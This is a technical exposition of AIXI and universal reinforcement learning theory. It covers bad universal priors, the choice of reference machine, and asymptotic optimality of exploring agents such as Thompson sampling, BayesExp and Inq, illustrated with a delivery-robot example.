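AIXI runs the same calculation with a universal mixture in place of the known environment. The programs in this mixture take the agent's actions as input. Each program reads an action, returns a percept, reads the next action, and so on, without access to actions the agent has not yet taken. Write $p: a_{1:m} \to e_{1:m}$ for a program that responds to the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

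$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\Big]\sum_{p:\,a_{1:m}\to e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that fit both the actual past and one possible future. AIXI does all its learning through this sum, which excludes any program that would have returned different percepts in the past. The bracket holds the discounted rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima are the backward calculation, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest total. AIXI carries out only this one action, then repeats the whole calculation with the new percept. Dividing by the probability of the past would turn the weights into ordinary probabilities, but it wouldn't change the choice because it would scale every action's total equally.

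### A decision over two days

Suppose the delivery robot will work for two days in a building with two elevators. One runs, and the other jams on its first ride and traps the robot, which earns nothing from then on. The stairs still earn 0.5, and a window on the stairs shows which elevator is moving. Two programs fit what the robot knows. "The left one runs" takes 3 bits on the reference machine (the universal machine used to measure program length), so its weight is 1/8. "The right one runs" takes 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16. As shares of the total, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

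The calculation begins with the second day. A robot that took the stairs on the first day has seen which elevator runs, and it can ride that one for a reward of 1. A robot that found a running elevator can ride it again for 1, and a trapped robot gets 0. Adding the first day's reward and averaging over the two programs gives the value of each first action:

- Left elevator: 2/3 × (1 + 1) + 1/3 × (0 + 0) = 1.33
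- Right elevator: 2/3 × (0 + 0) + 1/3 × (1 + 1) = 0.67
- Stairs: 2/3 × (0.5 + 1) + 1/3 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.50

AIXI takes the stairs because the maximum for the second day is to the right of the sum over the first day's percepts, so the second action can depend on what the robot saw through the window. A robot that looked only one day ahead would take the left elevator, which has an expected reward of 0.67 on the first day. A robot that had to fix both actions in advance would also take the left elevator, because the best such plan that begins with the stairs has an expected reward of only 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17.

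### What AIXI maximizes

The same example shows in what sense AIXI is optimal. Here is the total reward of three policies in each environment, with each policy's average under the prior.

| Policy | Left elevator runs | Right elevator runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left elevator both days | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Right elevator both days | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Stairs, then the elevator that runs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

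AIXI's policy, in the last row, has the highest average but is not the best in either environment. Genewein and colleagues state that, in general, AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but does not collect the highest reward in each. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a neural network's architecture and training method, not with a network already trained on large amounts of data. On any particular set of benchmarks, a more specialized learner may well beat AIXI.

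AIXI's formula requires someone to choose a discount and a reference machine, although Hutter calls AIXI a theory "without adjustable parameters" and says there are strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The choice of reference machine affects how many bits each hypothesis takes, and in the two-elevator building one extra bit can change the decision. If "the right one runs" took 5 bits instead of 4, the weights would be 4/5 and 1/5, and the left elevator would be worth 1.60. AIXI would take the left elevator, and if the right elevator is the one that runs, the robot would be stuck permanently. For a pure predictor, the same extra bit adds at most one bit to the total loss.

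### A measure of intelligence

AIXI's objective can also serve as a yardstick for other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then translated each part into mathematics. Rewards stand in for goals, because a designer can use them to set almost any task without having to explain it to the agent. The range consists of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit replaces the discount, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid because every fixed discount rate is too shortsighted for some task. A five-move horizon, for instance, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. As in Solomonoff's prior, simpler environments get more weight:

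$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with a typical question from an intelligence test. The obvious rule continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. People count 10 as the intelligent answer, so a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents that prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Ockham's razor. The test question is weak support because test writers pick sequences with simple continuations.

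The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment may give the full reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal there.

Legg and Hutter rank a few agents to show that the measure behaves sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low, because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the total. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation would rank above Deep Blue, since it can exploit easy patterns in many environments. It would still fail where the reward goes to any action that differs from the previous one, because its table does not record its last action. A version with a longer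 memory solves that problem. A version that also plans two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward and sliding down gives more than resting at the bottom. AIXI ranks highest. Legg and Hutter are unsure where to rank people, whose brains are largely specialized for the signals of human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes $K$. Legg and Hutter suggest generating many random programs, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and averaging the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

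AIXI ranks highest because of how the measure defines intelligence. Leike, who uses a version with discounting and scores between 0 and 1, points out that an agent's intelligence is defined as its value in the universal mixture, which AIXI maximizes. The measure also ignores how an agent produces its behavior. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an astronomically large table listing AIXI's action for every possible history of the first 44 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it did afterward.

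### Priors that ruin the agent

The guarantees for universal prediction hold for every universal machine, up to a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorists in the field prove only results of this kind. For an agent, changing the machine can change which action looks best, and the action determines what data the agent gets. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

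They rely on the fact that a universal prior must give every computable environment some weight, but that weight can be small. Anyone can scale a universal mixture down to a small fraction of its weight and give the rest to one environment of their choice. The result is still a universal mixture, and some universal machine has it as its prior.

The "indifference prior" makes every policy optimal for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, coded as 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask. Whenever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. In a universal mixture, random coin flips fill the program tape, so all masks are equally likely. With a lifetime of two days, a robot that chooses "stairs, stairs" expects the environment to receive each of the four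 possible sequences with probability 1/4, and so does a robot that makes any other choice. Observing the first day doesn't help, because the second bit of the mask is independent of the first. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

This construction is fragile because every program on the machine is longer than $m$ bits, and the tie no longer holds if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer assumed.

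The "dogmatic prior" does more damage and also works for infinite lifetimes. It is built from any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell." The prior mixes $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ has 10/11 of the weight, about 0.91, and $\xi$ has the remaining 1/11.

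Suppose that $\pi$ is "always take the stairs" and that the elevator in fact works every day. The stairs earn 0.5 a day under both hypotheses. For a ride, the punishing environment predicts nothing but zeros, and even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum reward of 1 from then on, the value of riding is at most

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 1 \approx 0.09.$$

The robot takes the stairs. The next day its calculation is the same, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture made identical predictions about the stairs, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative weights. A single successful ride would rule out the punishing environment, but the robot never takes one, and it loses 0.5 in reward every day. In general, AIXI with this prior deviates from $\pi$ only if the ordinary mixture's estimate of $\pi$'s future reward falls to 0.1 or below.

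Because $\pi$ can be almost any policy, the result applies even to very simple tasks. If an agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next binary digit, and $\pi$ gets one digit in three right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does no better than $\pi$, although random guessing would get half of them right. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever with any arm that gives a small reward. In his thesis, Leike extends the construction by pairing each environment with a version that punishes deviation from $\pi$, so it applies to Bayesian agents generally if their class contains environments from which they can't recover. It does not apply, for example, to a mixture that contains only ergodic MDPs, because punishment can't be permanent in those environments.

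### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A defender of AIXI might give up on averages and turn to Pareto optimality, a criterion that doesn't depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses.

Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose policy $\tilde\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two must then choose different actions after some history $h$ that both could reach. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in $h$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better, which contradicts the assumption. A short program can describe such an environment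 even if no program can compute $\pi$ itself, because it has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it favors $\pi$.

A delivery robot that stands still all day is Pareto optimal, because in some computable environment standing still on the first day earns the maximum reward forever after. The class of computable environments is so large that it contains such a "buddy" environment for any behavior. Restricting the class to POMDPs with finitely many states doesn't change this, since the buddy environments are of this kind.

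The intelligence measure's ranking of agents depends on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter show in three ways. First, for any version of the measure, there is an AIXI with a different reference machine whose score is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This follows from the dogmatic prior, with a terrible policy as the dogma. Second, AIXI can be kept fixed while the measure's reference machine is changed to give a weight of 0.9 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.1, and every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.9. Third, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

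Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They proposed limiting the machine's complexity and expected only minor effects among highly intelligent agents. The later results show that universality alone can't justify this expectation. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence.

That conclusion refutes the claim that the universal prior is unbiased, but it does not affect the mathematics of AIXI. AIXI still draws the right conclusions from its initial beliefs, and any agent that maximizes expected reward is optimal only relative to its beliefs. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes in a related setting, adopting Solomonoff's prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine.

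### How contrived are the bad machines?

One could object that these machines are contrived, since nobody would build an agent on a machine designed to make it fail. We can measure how contrived a machine is by how long an interpreter it and an ordinary reference machine each need to imitate the other. If both interpreters are short, neither machine can contain much hidden bias. Leike's thesis lists upper bounds on these lengths for the bad machines, where $U$ is the ordinary machine and $c$ is a small constant.

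| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)+c$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+c$ | $\lceil -\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |
| Gödel | $K(U)+K(\mathrm{PA})+c$ | 0 |

The Gödel prior is designed against AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that follows a policy only if it can prove the policy's promised rewards. On the machine that defines this prior, the usual axioms of arithmetic (PA) are too weak for any such proof, so the agent has no policy to follow.

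The table supports the reply for the indifference prior but not for the dogmatic one. For an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, the interpreter for the ordinary machine may take a million bits on the indifference machine, so a designer who insisted on short interpreters would have grounds to reject that machine. On the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same interpreter takes 4 bits. The length of the interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mostly on the dogma, and "always take the stairs" is a very short program. A predictor that used this dogmatic machine would be nearly as good as one that used the ordinary machine. Interpreter length is therefore the right measure of distance for prediction, but it doesn't capture the difference that matters to an agent. Leike and Hutter add that any such test needs an ordinary machine to compare with, so the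 designer would still have to choose that machine.

The machines that produce a dogmatic prior give a special status to one policy, which no one would do by accident when writing down a plain Turing machine with a small rule table. But nobody has proved that AIXI performs well on plain machines, and the two-elevator example shows that ordinary differences in program length can cause a permanent loss.

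### The search for a natural machine

A mathematical reason to prefer one universal machine would settle the matter. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find such a machine by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely. If this process reached a stable distribution, the machines that came up most often would be the natural ones. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable distribution exists.

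A stricter definition of universality doesn't help much. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes two requirements. Kolmogorov's is that a machine's shortest descriptions be at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Solomonoff's is stronger and requires that the machine can imitate every other machine once it has read a suitable prefix. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* illustrates the difference for machines that generate Solomonoff's prior. It describes one that matches every other machine's probabilities up to a constant factor but always begins by printing a digit, so it can't imitate a program that prints nothing. The stronger requirement excludes such machines but still allows dogmatic priors, which are universal mixtures in the full sense.

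A designer who averages over all universal machines still has to decide how much weight each machine gets, and that decision can reproduce any of the priors the average was supposed to replace. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that any such average is itself the prior of some universal machine, and conversely that every universal machine's prior is such an average. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine as a "Schelling point," a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do so. Those who prefer another language would add an interpreter for it. This convention would make results comparable and keep the constants small, but it would give a robot no information about which elevator runs.

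### Can data outweigh the choice?

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, discuss the choice of reference machine as part of a broader objection that the average over all computable worlds may not be what counts for an AI system that has to be useful in this one. Restricting the class of environments would require strong assumptions. A milder option is to choose a reference machine on which environments like the real world have short programs. They grant that the choice may matter in practice and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

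This is a good answer for prediction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that, in the ideal case, an average over machines shifts its weight toward those that predict a set of separate sequences from the same source well, and the average excess loss per sequence goes to zero as the set grows. Approximation makes the remedy less reliable. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that has learned to imitate one machine's prior and then faces environments drawn from another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but the bound multiplies the predictor's approximation error by up to $4^c$, where $c$ is the largest difference between the two machines' complexities. A difference of 10 bits gives a factor of about a million.

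Whether data can correct an agent's prior depends on what the data contain. The dogmatic robot could watch videos of a thousand other robots riding the elevator safely without lowering the weight it gives the punishing environment. That environment agrees with the ordinary mixture about everything the robot observes while it follows $\pi$, including the videos. Only the robot's own deviations from $\pi$ can provide evidence against the threat. If an engineer steered the robot into the elevator during its first week and it earned a reward there, that one ride would reduce the weight of the punishing environment to zero. A different dogmatic prior could favor an environment that punishes deviations only from the second week on, which would take a few more bits to specify the date.

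With a less maliciously chosen prior, an agent can learn more from others. In the two-elevator building, the robot could learn from a recording that the left elevator jams before it arrived, whichever program was shorter. Broad data can therefore correct many ordinary biases in the choice of machine, but not a belief about the results of actions the agent has never taken, if that belief fits everything the agent has seen.

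## How much an agent must explore to end up acting well

A Bayes-optimal agent tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. It may therefore stop exploring while there is still a better way to act, and never discover it. The dogmatic prior is designed to cause this failure, but Laurent Orseau proved in papers from 2010 and 2013 that ordinary priors cause it too.

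### When the current routine seems good enough

A Bayesian agent reliably learns the value of what it does. As Leike explains, while an agent follows a policy $\pi$, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

A robot that always takes the stairs eventually learns the correct reward for taking them. Its estimate for the elevator can stay wrong forever, because correct estimates are guaranteed only for the policy the robot follows.

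Orseau showed that no Bayes-optimal policy, including AIXI's, approaches the best possible value in every computable environment. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do so at least on average over time, according to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

The proof uses a simple environment, which the delivery robot can illustrate. The stairs earn 0.5 a day, but the elevator is defective. A robot that enters it on day $t$ earns nothing until only a fraction $1/t$ of its remaining discount weight is left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a ride on day 100 takes 44 days, after which the robot is back on the ground floor and can choose again.

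Suppose the robot kept entering this elevator from time to time forever. Whenever it entered, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$, so the robot's estimate of that value would also have to approach zero. But the defective building is deterministic and consistent with every percept, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. The robot therefore always assigns a value of at least $0.5w$ to taking the stairs. Once its estimate for riding drops below that, it stops riding, so it can enter the elevator only finitely many times.

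Let $T$ be a day after the robot's last elevator ride. Suppose a second building is identical until day $T$, when its elevator starts working perfectly and earning 1. This building is computable because its program only has to store the date. The robot has had the same experiences in both buildings, so it keeps taking the stairs and forever earns 0.5 a day less than it would by taking the elevator. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect." A prior that gives the defective building less weight can postpone the last ride but can't prevent it.

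### What "eventually optimal" can mean

Whether a policy is asymptotically optimal depends on the gap $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, the value the agent gives up by following $\pi$ from its current history onward. Theorists distinguish three main forms of asymptotic optimality.

| Form of asymptotic optimality | Requirement in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, the gap goes to zero |
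| In mean | The expected gap goes to zero |
| Weak | With probability 1, the average of all gaps up to step $t$ goes to zero |

The strong form implies both of the others, but neither the weak form nor the in-mean form implies the other. For example, suppose a robot knows that the elevator is best but takes a worthless route on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It meets the weak requirement because its mistakes become rare enough that its average gap goes to zero. It fails the in-mean requirement because the gap is certain to be large on each of those days.

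The other robot flips a biased coin on each day $2^k$ and, with probability $1/k$, takes the worthless route every day until day $2^{k+1}$. The chance that it is on this route on a given day goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But the probabilities $1/k$ add up to infinity, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many such stretches. By its end, each stretch makes up about half of the robot's days so far and has pushed the average gap back up.

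Hutter's older term for policies that approach the optimum throughout a class is "self-optimizing." He proved that Bayes-optimal policies have this property if, from the histories the Bayesian agent actually reaches, some sequence of policies does nearly as well as possible in every environment of the class. Ergodic MDPs with finitely many states meet this condition if the agent's horizon grows without limit. A policy can then ignore its history and explore from scratch in a fixed number of steps, which take up a shrinking fraction of the horizon. In the example with the reliable and the faulty building, a Bayes-optimal robot with a growing horizon ends up acting well with probability 1, whereas one with $\gamma = 0.9$ may abandon a reliable elevator forever. The defective elevator violates the condition because testing it uses up nearly the whole horizon.

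Leike points out that the theorem has caused confusion because it also applies to histories that another policy generated. If a thorough explorer gathers the data, a Bayesian agent learns enough from them to act almost optimally. An agent that explores first can't tell when it has learned enough to switch to the Bayes-optimal policy, because it would have to know the true environment to check.

### Why deterministic policies fail the strong test

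Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for all reasonable discount functions, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. Their argument is that a deterministic policy must either stop exploring or keep exploring, and each choice fails in some environment.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 a day by taking the stairs. The elevator is out of order, but it may start working on some unknown day and earn 1 a day from then on. Each time the robot checks the elevator and finds it broken, it loses one day's reward, which lowers its value by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot checks infinitely often and the elevator never works, its value falls at least 0.05 short of optimal infinitely often. If the robot stops checking after day $T$, it fails in the building where the elevator starts working on day $T+1$. With a growing horizon,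 a single lost day matters less and less, but an environment can then require a longer test. Leike gives an example in which the agent learns nothing unless it explores for an entire effective horizon, and it must do so infinitely often.

A randomized policy can avoid the dilemma. Suppose the robot checks the elevator on day $t$ with probability $1/t$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the robot never stops checking, but in the building where the elevator never works, the robot's gap on day $t$ is at most $0.5/t$. The gap measures expected loss before the robot makes its random choice, so it can shrink to zero even though the checks continue.

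Deterministic policies can meet the weak requirement under some discount functions, including the geometric one. Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that does this in deterministic computable environments. It acts as if the first hypothesis on its list that fits the data were true, except during bursts of exploration. The approach fails if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as it does with a discount weight of $1/t^2$. In that case, an agent that starts exploring at step 100 and continues for its whole horizon has spent 95% of its steps on this one burst by step 2,000, and the average gap does not converge.

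Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no asymptotically optimal agent is computable. The deterministic case is simple. An environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program picks. The agent then earns 0 forever in a computable environment where almost any other behavior would earn 1. So no program can implement the agents below when their class contains every computable environment, though programs can run them on smaller classes.

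### Thompson sampling

The American statistician William Thompson proposed a simple way to explore in bandit problems in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
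2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights with everything observed in the meantime.

The fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight that the horizon leaves out shrinks toward zero as the agent ages.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.05$, a delivery robot that uses Thompson sampling commits to each draw for 29 days. If it draws the reliable building, it rides the elevator every day, and if it draws the faulty one, it takes the stairs. The Bayes-optimal robot gives up on the elevator for good when failures outnumber successes by two. At that point the reliable building has a weight of 1/17, so the Thompson sampling robot will still draw it in about one period out of 17. Periods on the stairs don't reduce this chance, so if the elevator is reliable, the robot will eventually find out.

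Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any discount function, provided the true environment has positive prior weight. Leike's thesis gives the intuition. If the agent draws an environment whose predicted rewards are too high, it earns less than predicted, and that environment loses weight. If the predicted rewards are too low, the agent may learn nothing from that draw, but it will sometimes draw the true environment and then earn more than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted. The actual proof uses a different, statistical argument, because in stochastic environments bad luck can make a true hypothesis look false.

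Thompson sampling does not achieve the strong form because it commits to one hypothesis for a whole horizon. In a version of the paper's counterexample, the stairs earn 0.5 a day, and an old freight elevator stands two days' walk away. As far as the robot knows, the elevator could enter service on any future date and would then earn 1 a day, but it never enters service. Each failed trip rules out the dates up to that point, while later dates keep their weight, so the robot goes to look infinitely often. After one day's walk, the best choice in the true building is to turn back, which has a value of 0.45 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot keeps walking because the hypothesis it drew includes a working elevator. Walking on has a value of at most 0.405 in the true building, so a gap of at least 0.045 recurs forever.

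The random draw keeps the robot's expected loss small before the trip begins, but the robot makes no further draw once it is halfway there. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent redrawing at every step could achieve strong asymptotic optimality under strict assumptions about the discount. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### BayesExp

Thompson sampling explores only as a by-product of pursuing rewards under some hypothesis. In 2013 Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp, which sets aside periods for exploration alone. It measures how much an agent learns by information gain, the amount by which new observations reduce the entropy of the agent's weights. This entropy, $-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$, measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. With equal weights on the two buildings, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit. One ride changes the weights to 0.8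 and 0.2, or the reverse, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The information gain is therefore 0.28 bits for the ride and zero for a day on the stairs.

At each decision, BayesExp calculates the largest expected information gain of any policy over the effective horizon. If this gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon and ignores rewards. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action. The threshold slowly falls to zero. When failures outnumber successes by two, the robot still has 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and a dozen rides would remove nearly all of it. Once the threshold falls to 0.2, the robot therefore rides 16 times in a row, although a Bayes-optimal robot would never ride again.

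BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of stochastic environments, provided that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the effective horizon. This ratio is roughly the time the agent spends exploring. Each burst of exploration lasts $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps and is expected to remove at least $\varepsilon_t$ bits of uncertainty. Since the agent can't remove more uncertainty than it started with, the number of bursts is at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon_t$. A designer can choose a suitable threshold $\varepsilon_t$ whenever the horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

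Seeking information gain differs from seeking surprise. Aslanides compared an agent that seeks information gain with two that seek percepts they consider improbable. In a small maze with a tile that emitted random signals, both surprise-seekers stayed to watch the noise, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn, while the information-seeker moved on. In an ordinary maze, using the more flexible of two models, the information-seeker had visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the surprise-seekers.

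### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, combined the search for information with random choice. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), considers "expeditions" of every length. An expedition of $m$ steps is the plan with the highest expected information gain over those steps. At each step, Inq considers expeditions that begin now and expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of a particular expedition with probability

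$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. One-step expeditions get at most half of all decisions, for example, and two-step expeditions at most a sixth.

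Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, so to complete one of ten steps, it has to make the same unlikely choice ten times in a row. At any point along the way it will probably turn back, which is how it avoids Thompson sampling's problem with the freight elevator. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may look inefficient, but the value of an agent that always completed long expeditions would drop sharply infinitely often.

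Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. The prior must also have finite entropy, so the weights are proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ instead of $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The proof has three steps:

1. The prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so the expected information gain of every expedition goes to zero, and the probability of exploring goes to zero with it.
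2. If even the most informative expedition of $m$ steps has almost nothing to teach, the agent's predictions for every $m$-step plan must be almost correct, including plans it has not tried.
3. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq takes this action almost all the time.

The argument fails when the horizon grows. Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but the number of steps that matter may grow faster than Inq can learn to predict them. Cohen and colleagues suspect, without much confidence, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They also describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 proof shows only that it is asymptotically optimal in mean.

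### Tests in small mazes

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested several of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent sees only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for each collision with a wall. One tile looks empty but holds a dispenser that gives the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step it spends there. The best policy is to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average of 75 points per step. The agents started with a uniform prior and used a discount factor of 0.99. For each decision, a planning program sampled 600 possible futures and looked six steps ahead. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

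The approximately Bayes-optimal agent almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, it settled for a mediocre dispenser and never found a better one, a small-scale example of the good enough effect. Even so, Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent in the standard maze. Aslanides reports that Thompson sampling didn't find the dispenser before step 50 in any of the 50 runs, though it did beat a standard learning algorithm that explores by taking random actions.

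Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons why Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent. Each hypothesis places the dispenser on one particular tile, so the Thompson sampling agent walks to that tile and waits there for a whole planning period, even though a few steps without a reward would make the hypothesis unlikely. And if the tile is more than six steps away, the planner's search doesn't reach any reward, and the agent does nothing useful. The Bayesian agent spreads its weight over all unvisited tiles, so it keeps moving. Thompson sampling needs less computation, since it plans with one environment instead of a hundred. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, the difference between them shrank.

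Cohen and colleagues used the same software and settings to compare Inq with Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On 10 × 10 grids the three performed about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids Inq matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling, which suffers more from the short planning horizon when the dispenser is likely to be far away.

These experiments test the planner better than they test the theorems. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 299 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so an agent that commits to a hypothesis for only six steps isn't following the procedure that Leike and colleagues analyzed. The mazes also never change, so an agent that has searched every tile has no reason to search again, while the proofs are about environments where something better may appear at any time.

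### Early losses

Asymptotic optimality does not depend on what happens in any finite number of steps. A robot that stands still for its first million days and then runs Inq is still strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues think a guaranteed speed of convergence is probably impossible for such broad classes of environments.

The bound in Inq's proof can be very weak. For one-step expeditions with $\eta = 1$, the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is at most the entropy of the prior divided by the prior weight of the true environment. If that weight is $2^{-100}$, the bound is about $10^{30}$ times the entropy. The bound for pure prediction was only 69.3 for a 100-bit hypothesis, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight. Inq may learn much faster than its bound guarantees, but nobody has proved that it does.

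An agent with a better long-run guarantee can do much worse for a long time, as Leike and colleagues show with a bandit problem. Each day, a robot can take a service elevator that earns 0.995 or one of 1,000 numbered elevators. One numbered elevator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but the robot doesn't know which one is right. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal weights on the 1,000 hypotheses, the Bayes-optimal policy is to take the service elevator every day. Over 1,000 days, this earns 5 less in total than a robot that knew the right elevator. Thompson sampling never takes the service elevator, because it isn't the best choice under any single hypothesis. It tries the numbered elevators one after another until it finds the right one, which takes about 500 attempts on average and loses about 500 in total reward.

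This calculation assumes that the Thompson sampling robot draws a new hypothesis every day. It would lose more if it stayed with each worthless elevator for an effective horizon of 299 days. Even with daily draws, its total loss stays above the Bayes-optimal robot's until day 100,000, about 270 years in. After that, Thompson sampling's better guarantee gives it the lower total loss.

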